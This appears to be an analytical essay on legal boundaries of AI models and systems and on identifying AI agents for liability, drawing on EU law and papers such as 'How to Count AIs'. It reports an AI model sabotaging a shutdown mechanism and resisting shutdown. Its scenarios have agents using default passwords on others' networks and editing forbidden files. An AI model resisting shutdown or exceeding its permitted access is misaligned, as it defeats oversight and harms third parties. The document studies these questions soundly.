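They sort the parts of a chatbot or agent by asking whether each part is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. The architecture doesn't consist of trained parameters, but they include it in the model because the weights can't produce any output without it.

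| Item | What it is | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers set by training | Yes |
| Adapter | a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model | Yes |
| User's prompt | the request somebody types | No |
| System prompt | standing instructions from the developer | No |
| Activations | intermediate results of one calculation | No |
| Document collection | text that the system can search and add to the context | No |
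| Temperature | a setting for how random the choice of tokens is | No |
| Filter | software that blocks some inputs or outputs | Possibly, if it has trained parameters |

Suppose the payroll company wants its agent to know the overtime rules in three countries. Putting the rules into a searchable folder changes the system but not the model. If the engineer instead trains an adapter on the same rules, the model changes, even if the agent then gives exactly the same answers. This distinction depends on where the information is stored, much like the storage rule for drawing a boundary, but only information in trained weights counts as part of the model.

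Filters are the hardest item to classify. A filter that looks for a list of banned words contains no trained parameters, so it belongs only to the system. Sun and colleagues treat trained parts as one model if they produce a single output together and can't produce it separately, so an adapter belongs to the model it modifies. A trained filter that can run without the main model would presumably be a second model in the same system.

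They also place the training data "within the scope of the model", because the data shaped the weights. This doesn't follow from their definition, since the data are neither parameters nor architecture, and people who download an open model usually don't get its training data. It may still be a sensible way to decide which company must answer complaints about the data.

Companies use "model" and "system" more loosely than standards and laws do. OpenAI called its safety document for GPT-3 a "model card" but switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that are part of the product around the model. Sun and colleagues argue that a company selling a model and filters as one package should keep its duties as a model provider, whatever it calls the package.

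### AlienChat, ChatGPT and Clearview

Sun and colleagues apply their definitions to three legal disputes. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. The app used another company's language model. The developers argued that any such model can write sexual text and that they had only given users access to the model. The court pointed to the developers' changes to the system prompt, the safety settings and the design of the conversations, which led the app to produce explicit text on a large scale.

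All of these changes were to the system, so the definitions fit the verdict. But they don't explain it, because the court also had to find that the changes caused the explicit text, which a list of parts doesn't establish. If the model had produced the same text without the developers' instructions, the system would have had the same parts, but the developers would have had a better defense.

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for using personal data in training. The service returned after OpenAI added information and privacy controls for users. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed any personal data from the model. The restriction applied to the service in Italy, but training had already shaped the model's weights. Because OpenAI supplied both the model and the service, the distinction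 mattered less than it would have if separate companies had supplied them.

Clearview AI sells facial recognition. By 2024 its database held more than 50 billion images. The database stores each face as a list of numbers that Clearview's software can compare with a new photograph. A US settlement restricted access to the database but not the recognition algorithm, so Clearview could still sell the algorithm separately. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia concluded that the lists of numbers were themselves biometric data about identifiable people.

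Under the proposed definitions, the trained algorithm is the model, and the database is another part of the system. These definitions fit the American settlement well, but that doesn't prove the Americans were right. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that whether a list of numbers counts as biometric data is a separate legal question.

### Agents that add tools and subagents

The definitions are easy to apply at the start of the payroll repair. The model is the weights and architecture, and the system also includes the harness. Suppose the agent then connects to a holiday lookup from an online marketplace, writes and runs a short script, and starts a subagent. The weights don't change, so the model's boundary stays the same.

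The system's boundary is much harder to follow, because the definition includes "any additional components" and Sun and colleagues leave open whether these include an agent's tools. One of their criteria suggests a partial answer, since it treats a component as part of the system's configuration and not as a temporary state of a calculation. If the harness saves the lookup's address in its settings, the lookup would belong to the system, but a script that runs for two seconds and disappears would not. However, the lookup might do the same job if the agent used it once without saving the address.

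Subagents are easier to classify because Sun and colleagues allow one AI system to contain another. A subagent can be a system itself and also part of the main agent's system. If it uses a cheaper model than the main agent, the larger system contains two models.

But suppose the tax office replaces its service with an agent, and the payroll company's agent sends it a question. Like a subagent, the tax office's agent receives text and returns text. It is outside the payroll company's system only if we count it as part of the environment, and the definition has no test for what belongs to the environment. Wegner's critics raised a similar objection about two programs that exchange messages.

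Sun and colleagues think regulators should look for separable parts that different parties control. By that principle, the tax office's agent would be a separate system because the tax office controls it, while the subagent would remain part of the payroll company's system. This seems right, but the answer depends on who controls each agent, and the technical definition adds little.

### Changes after release in the EU's AI Act

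The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Under the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system must have some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a chatbot with frozen weights also counts.

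The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes the European Commission's answer that an agent will contain at least a general-purpose model and will usually have an interface, which makes it an AI system. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model's provider therefore has duties for the model and the agent's provider has duties for the system.

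The strictest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Repairing a payroll program is not normally a high-risk use. If the company wanted to sell an agent that ranks applicants, it would first have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the agent meets the Act's requirements on things like accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. A later "substantial modification" can make a new assessment necessary. This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

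Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, interprets this rule as a test of whether a system is still the same system. Under the Act's preamble, a system changed in this way should count as "a new AI system", which supports that reading. One of the preamble's examples is a change of operating system, so replacing an ordinary program could legally create a new AI system even if the model's weights stay the same. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists library and firmware upgrades among the changes that might have the same effect.

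A system can also keep learning without becoming a new one if its provider planned the changes. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on credit-scoring agents that change their harness, explains that the provider has to determine these changes at the first assessment and describe them in the technical documentation. The provider of the recruitment agent might document that the agent can save notes on what different job titles mean. If the agent instead saved a note to prefer applicants who live nearby, and this led to unlawful discrimination, the note could be a substantial modification, even if both kinds of note were single lines in the same file.

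The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect in July 2026 and did not change either definition. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for sensitive uses and by 12 months for AI in certain regulated products. The duties for credit scoring, one of the sensitive uses, now begin on 2 December 2027.

Ferrario describes a hospital whose software sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the software every night for about a month, adds rules to make it fairer to older patients and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't supervise. The provider says it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians disagree.

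Under Ferrario's own test, a system remains the same system if it keeps its function, its list of commitments (such as accuracy and fairness) and its overall level of success in meeting them. The hospital's software would probably fail this test, unless the provider had planned for these changes. But if the level has to be exactly the same, even a small drop in accuracy would end one system and begin another. Somebody has to choose how large a drop matters, as with the cutoff in Simon's building.

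The Act also has no general test for whether two systems on sale at the same time count as the same one. Ferrario gives the example of a company that offers airports two face-recognition systems built on the same models, one faster and more expensive than the other. Without such a test, it is unclear whether a fault found in one should lead to corrective action on the other.

### Whether drift fits the rules

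Nannini and colleagues think agents expose a deeper problem in EU product law. An official guide to that law has a three-part test for when a software change creates a new product:

1. The change alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate.
2. It introduces a different kind of hazard or raises the level of risk.
3. Somebody puts the modified product on the market or into service.

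The test works for an update that a company releases on a specific date. But an agent's behavior can drift as it accumulates notes and changes how it uses its tools. Nannini and colleagues say this drift is continuous, with no single moment of modification, and they doubt that the third condition applies when one installed copy changes by itself. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

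The changes in most current agents need not be untraceable, because they are edits to files and a harness can record each one when it happens. But 500 notes might each be harmless and together make the agent unfair to some applicants, so no single edit is obviously the substantial modification. Good records would let the provider test the agent after every 50 notes, say, and narrow down when the problem began.

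Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is manageable for an agent with three fixed tools. If the agent has a shell, the provider could at least list the folders, accounts and network addresses its permissions allow it to use. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires a software bill of materials for coding agents sold as installable, networked software.

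The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. EU officials have reportedly asked about agents that acted outside their test environments, and lawyers disagree over whether the exemption applies.

### A third of the original computing power

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a model provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission presumes a modification above that threshold significantly changes the model's abilities, generality or risk.

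The threshold is very high. Suppose the original company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, and later training uses the same amount of computation per token. The payroll company would have to train the model on more than five trillion tokens of its own to become a provider. Ten million tokens of payroll records would be 1/500,000 of that amount.

If a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original training took, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for one that poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

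Whether a change creates a new model depends partly on who makes it, because the threshold applies only to anyone other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that anything the original provider builds on the same large training run remains the same model in law, including versions fine-tuned for special purposes. An outsider who does the same training could become the provider of a new model, though with duties limited to the modification.

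The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Sun and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behavior, while much larger updates may change little. Computing power also doesn't measure changes to the harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine greatly improved a coding agent without any training, so the model would count as unchanged under this rule.

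That may be reasonable for a rule about models, since improving the harness changes the system. But no similar number exists for systems, and the rule on substantial modification applies mainly to high-risk ones. An ordinary coding agent could therefore rewrite most of its harness without counting as a new model or needing a new assessment.

### Software as a product that can injure people

EU liability law instead draws the boundary to decide who pays when a defective product harms somebody. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products that reached the market after 9 December, and the old law covers those sold before 9 December, so neither covered products that went on sale that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

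The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its preamble adds that this is true whether the software runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The preamble includes AI systems but excludes "the mere source code of software", which it counts as information.

An online service can also be part of a product. If the product couldn't perform one of its functions without the service, as with live traffic data in a navigation system, the service is a "related service" and counts as a component. The manufacturer can be liable for a defect in the service if it supplied the service or agreed to its use. Internet access itself doesn't count, because a manufacturer can't reasonably control it.

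The tax service fits this description because the payroll program can't calculate withholding without it. A model on a provider's server fits it too. Both are outside the boundary under the rule about shipped code, but this directive can include them because its test depends on what would stop working without them and who arranged the connection.

It is less clear whether the product includes a tool that the agent finds during a run. According to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. That suggests a lookup tool the agent picks from a marketplace is outside the product. But the manufacturer designed the agent to search for tools and connect to them, and a court might treat that as consent. Even if the tool is outside the product, the court has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products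 on the agent when deciding whether the agent is defective.

The directive treats learning as part of a product's design. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after its sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

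If continued learning substantially modifies a product, the directive's preamble treats the product as newly on the market when the modification happens. For liability, this answers Nannini and colleagues' doubt about a copy that changes by itself. It may also restart the usual ten-year limit on claims. But the rule depends on identifying a particular moment of modification, and there may not be one if the product drifts gradually.

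A person or company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Only a natural or legal person can take on this liability, so an agent that rewrites its own harness can't take it over from the company that made the agent.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and a purely financial loss isn't enough. The employee who got $900 instead of $950 would therefore need to rely on other law. If the coding agent deleted an engineer's family photos while working on the engineer's own laptop, the engineer might have a claim, unless a free backup restored the photos.

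### The declared boundary in US federal security

US federal agencies determine what belongs to a system by declaring an authorization boundary, which lists the approved components. If a coding agent connects to an unlisted holiday lookup service, that service is outside the boundary until an official approves it. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, two careful people could disagree about whether the service is part of the system. Under the federal rule they would reach the same answer, but the list may be out of date, and a single entry for a Python interpreter would permit any script the agent writes.

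American guidance on agents is at an early stage. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its federal security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In April 2026 federal banking regulators replaced their older guidance on models, but the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* notes that the regulators also announced a request for information on how banks use AI.

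Sun and colleagues support a similar declaration for AI models in Europe, with the provider stating in its documentation exactly where its model ends. This would prevent some arguments about whether filters and adapters are part of the model. But a provider that draws its own boundary has a reason to leave out components it doesn't want to be responsible for, whereas in the federal system an official has to approve the list.

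## Identifying which AI acted when agents copy, merge and disappear

A company with an exact list of its approved components may still not know which agent caused some damage. The agent may have belonged to somebody else or stopped running the same afternoon. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030.

### Seventeen copies and a home network

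Somebody lets the AI assistant Claude 6.1-Agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. Small, cheap agents using an open model, Qwen-3-Mini, probe the router and survey nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the home's devices, coordinates with the other agents. Twenty minutes later, Alexa announces that connectivity can improve by 60%.

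After three months, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defense contractor's, because one or more AI agents entered default passwords. The Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had consulted MeshBoost, an AI service that maps networks. An agent that gave its name as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorized one of the routes, but nobody admits to running that agent.

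Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The answer depends on what counts as one.

| Counting by | One actor is | Number in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Model | everything with the same weights | Three named models, plus whatever Alexa and MeshBoost use |
| Instance | each running copy | 18 Claudes, plus an unknown number of others |
| Task | everything doing the same job | About five: measuring, analyzing, probing, running the home's devices and mapping |
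| Shared goals | everything working toward the same result | Perhaps one, perhaps several |

The unidentified build could be one of the 18 Claudes or a nineteenth. Counting actors by task separates the Claudes, since they had different jobs. Counting by goal gives one actor if every agent was only trying to speed up this connection, but at least two if MeshBoost was also collecting data for its own purposes. Which of these was the case may not be recorded in any log.

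In another version of the story, a criminal has removed the safeguards from a GPT-7 instance and told it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Fifteen Qwen agents help it lay a trap for an innocent Claude instance. The models are the same as before and the logs might look similar, but Claude and the Qwen agents are now on opposite sides.

### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity, one of two things that Arbel and colleagues say an investigator might want to know, connects an AI's act to the human behind it, much as banking rules connect a payment to a customer. People who might be liable have a reason to hide this connection, and starting a new AI instance is far easier than stealing somebody's identity.

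Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units, each with its own coherent set of goals. Its proponents want the law to be able to penalize such a unit directly, for example by taking away its money. The human owner may be abroad, dead or broke, and even a careful owner can't check every decision an agent makes. They compare the AI to a shop employee who commits murder. The law may hold the shop liable if it hired carelessly, but it also punishes the employee. Their argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious, only to act as if they have goals and to change their behavior when incentives change.

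A thought experiment about twins shows why penalties have to match goals. Whenever Anna or Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then happily confess to everything Betty does, so the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI could resemble the twins in either case.

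Tests by Palisade Research, cited by Arbel and colleagues, provide a little evidence on which pair is the better comparison. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, but it resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when the prompt added that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues conclude that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. That may be right, but if a few words in a prompt can change how a model acts, its goals may not be stable enough for thick identity.

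They list six reasons why sorting AIs into such units is hard:

- Swarms: the Claudes in the story might be one agent or 18.
- Cross-model coordination: models from different companies can work together so closely that dividing them by maker misses the point.
- Replacement: an agent can carry on while its weights, instructions and context all change, like the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank.
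- Short lives: one instance lasts for a single job and another for years, so it is hard to find a rule that suits both.
- Copying: somebody can copy only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation, and it is unclear which copy continues the original.
- Observability: nobody can read goals from the weights, and two instances with different goals may behave alike.

Ordinary software already had some of these problems. Every copy of the Morris worm had the same purpose, so its thick identity was clear, but its thin identity was harder to establish because the code didn't contain Morris's name.

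### Alef, an air traffic system with no fixed parts

Karnow described a similar problem in 1996 with an imaginary air traffic control system called Alef. Alef consists of many agents, which run on aircraft, airport vehicles, satellites and computers in control towers. Aircraft and radar manufacturers wrote some of them, and pilots, controllers and weather stations wrote others. Alef also writes some itself. Agents join and leave all the time, so Alef might route the same flight differently on two days.

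Alef's mistakes come from the same flexibility that makes it useful. It might learn that collision warnings sound long before a crash is likely, and start routing planes closer to obstacles. It might mistake a pilot's sudden descent to avoid another plane for a fuel problem. Engineers can add a rule against each known mistake, but Karnow thinks enough fixed rules would destroy the judgment people wanted from Alef.

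Suppose Alef sends a plane into a mountain. To win damages, the victims' families would normally have to prove two kinds of causation. Cause in fact means, roughly, that the crash wouldn't have happened without the defendant's act. Proximate cause is the test courts use to decide which causes carry legal responsibility, and it depends largely on what a reasonable person should have foreseen. Karnow's example is a factory that has safely tested billions of matches in a room full of inert gas. If oxygen leaks in and the next match blows up the factory, people blame the leak, even though the match was also necessary for the explosion.

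Karnow argues that this second test fails for Alef. No programmer could have foreseen the particular misjudgment, so a court should treat it like an unexpected storm and excuse the humans. Blaming the software doesn't work either, because a program can't pay damages and no agent lasts long enough to single out. The agents change from moment to moment, so Karnow describes the error as "caused by all and none of the transitory participating elements".

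### Making the owner pay without finding the part

A court doesn't need to find the faulty agent if it can hold Alef's operator liable. Arbel and colleagues note that a corporation can be responsible for an employee's wrongdoing even when nobody knows which employee did it. Karnow discusses a 1948 California case in which two people fired guns and one of them hit the victim, but nobody knew which. The court held both liable unless one could prove his innocence. Karnow answers that the case only moved the burden of proof, which courts rarely do. But moving it would be enough here, because Alef's operator would then have to prove that its vanished agents were harmless.

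Karnow's claim about foresight is also too strong. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that the type of output an existing AI system produces is generally foreseeable, even if the particular output isn't. Nobody could predict which of Alef's agents would misread an altitude, but a crash is the type of harm people expect from bad air traffic control.

Herbosch, a law professor, thinks that AI agents need adjustments to existing liability law, not a new system. He thinks the case for strict liability, which makes a party pay even if it was careful, is strongest when the victim had no choice about the AI. An example is a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car, since the car's developer and user can do more to prevent the accident. But such systems can also benefit people who never pay for them, so he adds that full liability might discourage some useful ones.

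Under strict liability, the families would still have to prove that Alef caused the crash, but presumably not which of its agents did. So if somebody operates Alef as a whole, Karnow's argument doesn't show that the families would go uncompensated.

Nobody operates the whole system in the home-network story. Herbosch assumes for simplicity that all the suppliers behind an AI agent form a single "developer", but the story has several suppliers. A strict rule for whoever deployed the agents might require the homeowner, who only tapped "Yes", to pay. To recover the money from the supplier at fault, the homeowner would need to find out which agent did what.

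### Insurance and identifiers

Karnow proposes a form of insurance called the Turing Registry as a remedy. A developer submits an agent, and the registry estimates its risk. An agent that can make many decisions on its own, or could reach a power grid, costs more to insure. The registry then adds an encrypted certificate to the agent, and airlines, hotels and other sites admit only certified agents. If a certified agent was a cause in fact of damage, the registry pays without examining fault or proximate cause.

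Agents that rewrite and copy themselves are difficult to certify, because the code that did the damage may not be the code the registry examined. Karnow proposes certifying the messages between agents instead. Each site rejects any message without an encrypted tag, so it doesn't need to determine where an agent begins or ends.

The tags prove only that a message came through a certified channel, not that the message is sensible. The registry also has to price the risk of agents that will change after inspection. Karnow concedes that the registry might not cover people outside the network, such as neighbors who lose power because Alef diverted it. The defense contractor might not be covered either, since an access point that accepts a default password probably doesn't check tags.

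Another remedy is to give each instance an identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and other researchers proposed identifiers for instances as small as a single chat session, with information about the system attached. Somebody dealing with an agent could look up its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact. Arbel and colleagues think such a scheme could provide thin identity but not thick identity. The 18 Claudes would each have an identifier, but the identifiers wouldn't show whether the instances shared a goal.

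An identifier also has to be hard to fake. Anybody can type "build 3847.20b", so the agent would need to sign its messages with a secret key. A person who runs an open model on a private computer can leave the identifier out, so sites would have to block agents without one for the scheme to work. Once an instance has ended, its identifier is useful only if somebody kept a record of the instance.

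### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A public registry lists its owners.

Each A-corp has a secret key. The AI that holds the key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and issue tokens that give other AIs narrower powers. In the home-network story, Claude might hold the key to "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291". One copy would get a token to inspect network settings but not change them, and another would get a token to spend up to $100. The Qwen agents' tokens would let them look at nearby routers and take notes. A bank or supplier would check a token against the registry, much as a browser checks a website's certificate, without having to decide whether two copies are the same agent.

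Any act an AI performs with a valid token counts as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp can't escape liability by blaming a subagent. The A-corp's owners normally risk only what they have invested, but courts could hold them liable for more if they put in too little money or used the A-corp for fraud.

This works well for bank transfers and contracts, where the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that has no token. It works less well for the story's central event, because an agent that enters a default password doesn't present a token and the access point doesn't request one. Under the proposal, an act without the certificate is not legally the A-corp's act. Investigators might still trace the agent through the company that sold it computing time, but the law would need a separate rule to make an A-corp liable for acts its agents never signed.

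Arbel and colleagues recognize that voluntary use won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to check its credentials, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They think the law should eventually require AI agents to register before they act in public and require businesses to check. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care.

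### Whether competition would produce coherent agents

A-corps are also supposed to provide thick identity without anyone having to work out an AI's goals. An agent can do nothing without resources, above all computing power. The argument is that if A-corps hold those resources, the AI with the key has a strong reason to share it only with AIs that have the same goals.

Suppose one Claude is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul Claude holds the A-corp's key. It might let the other compare prices for a car to the airport, but not buy tickets. If the other proves reliable, it can get more powers later. If an A-corp gave both Claudes full control, each might rush to spend the money before the other did. The A-corp would then run out of funds and could no longer pay for the computing power its AIs run on. Over time, the surviving A-corps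 would be those whose managers pursue compatible goals. Arbel and colleagues call A-corps "markets for personal identity".

This is plausible because ordinary companies often fail when their managers fight each other. But companies can also survive for decades with departments that work against each other, especially if they have plenty of money. And selection favors A-corps that keep their resources, which isn't the same as obeying the law, since a well-run fraud also has coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues expect damages and confiscation to make crime unprofitable, but that depends on catching the culprit, which is the problem A-corps are supposed to solve. They cite the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

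Selection also works only after failures, and an A-corp can do a lot of damage before it goes bankrupt. The paper promises replies to the objections about single catastrophic harms and about criminals who switch identities, but its section on objections contains neither reply. It does address a related worry, that an AI might behave well only until it is rich enough to misbehave. It replies that the law could allow an A-corp's assets to be monitored and seized, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping it.

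Human ownership also weakens the incentive. An owner can take out all the money and close the A-corp, so the AIs never securely control the resources meant to motivate them. Arbel and colleagues admit this in a footnote and suggest that owners might let AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. It isn't clear how a subagent that exists for two minutes could use a salary.

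Herbosch has a more basic doubt about making AIs legal persons, because they can't yet function independently in many settings and would need humans to represent them. Arbel and colleagues answer that this doubt already seems dated, because agents can handle longer and longer tasks. They are right about the trend, but their argument also requires agents to have lasting goals of their own, and being able to handle longer tasks doesn't give them such goals.

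### An agent whose parts all change

Suppose the payroll company's coding agent gets a new model in January and new standing instructions in March. In June an engineer deletes its notes and starts a new memory file. By July, only its harness, name and user account are the same as in December.

Arbel and colleagues draw on philosophical theories of what makes a person the same over time to identify AI agents. They set aside physical continuity, since one conversation with a model can involve chips in several data centers. They prefer theories in the tradition of John Locke, which identify an agent by beliefs and desires that work together to produce actions. But they concede that these theories don't settle how much can change before one agent ends and another begins. In practice, the answer depends on why someone wants to identify the agent.

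Identifying which AI acted hardly matters for repair. If an agent starts editing the wrong files, the engineer needs to know what it consists of now, what has changed, and when. The engineer can restore the old memory file and rerun the task, then do the same with the old instructions, until the fault disappears. If four copies of the agent share one faulty instruction file, a single edit fixes them all, but if each has its own notes, the engineer has to check all four.

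A lasting name tied to an owner works best for compensation. If an agent deletes a customer's records in December, the customer should still have a claim against the company in July, even if the company has updated the model since. An A-corp would keep its debts through such changes, just as an ordinary corporation does when its entire staff changes.

A penalty, however, can deter an agent only if the goals behind the act still exist. Cutting the agent's computing budget in July might make the company more careful, but whatever led the agent to delete the records may have disappeared with the old weights in January. Thin identity therefore survives replacement better than thick identity.

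A similar question affects how companies retire models. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that preserving the weights won't have the intended effect if the relevant agent is an instance or a swarm rather than the weights. Under their proposal, an agent survives as long as its A-corp does. They admit this is incomplete because an instance might still resist its own shutdown.

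Testing needs the strictest standard, because a test result applies only to the exact combination of parts tested. A safety test from December is weak evidence about the agent in July. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026), even a test from the same morning can mislead, because the model gets a new context at every step. The agent may have a role (repairing payroll code), a goal (making the Canadian tests pass) and a rule (never editing the tax tables), but the rule can affect a step only if it is in the model's context at that step.

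Perrier and Bennett divide an agent's log into windows of several steps and check each window for two conditions:

- Occurrence: for every ingredient, there is some step at which it is active.
- Co-instantiation: there is some step at which every ingredient is active.

Every window that meets the second condition also meets the first, but a window can meet only the first. This happens if the role is active only at step one, the goal only at step two and the rule only at step three. The weak persistence score is the share of windows that meet the first condition, and the strong score is the share that meet the second. If all ten windows meet the first condition and four meet the second, the weak score is 1.0 and the strong score is 0.4.

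An agent with those scores might describe its rule perfectly when asked, because the question leads the harness to retrieve the rule. Ten minutes later the harness might shorten the history and drop the rule, and the agent might then edit the tax tables. Even a strong score of 1.0 wouldn't exclude this, because the agent may have made the edit at a different step from the one where all three ingredients were active. A tester would have to check what was in the agent's context when it made the edit and, if the rule was there, whether the model followed it.
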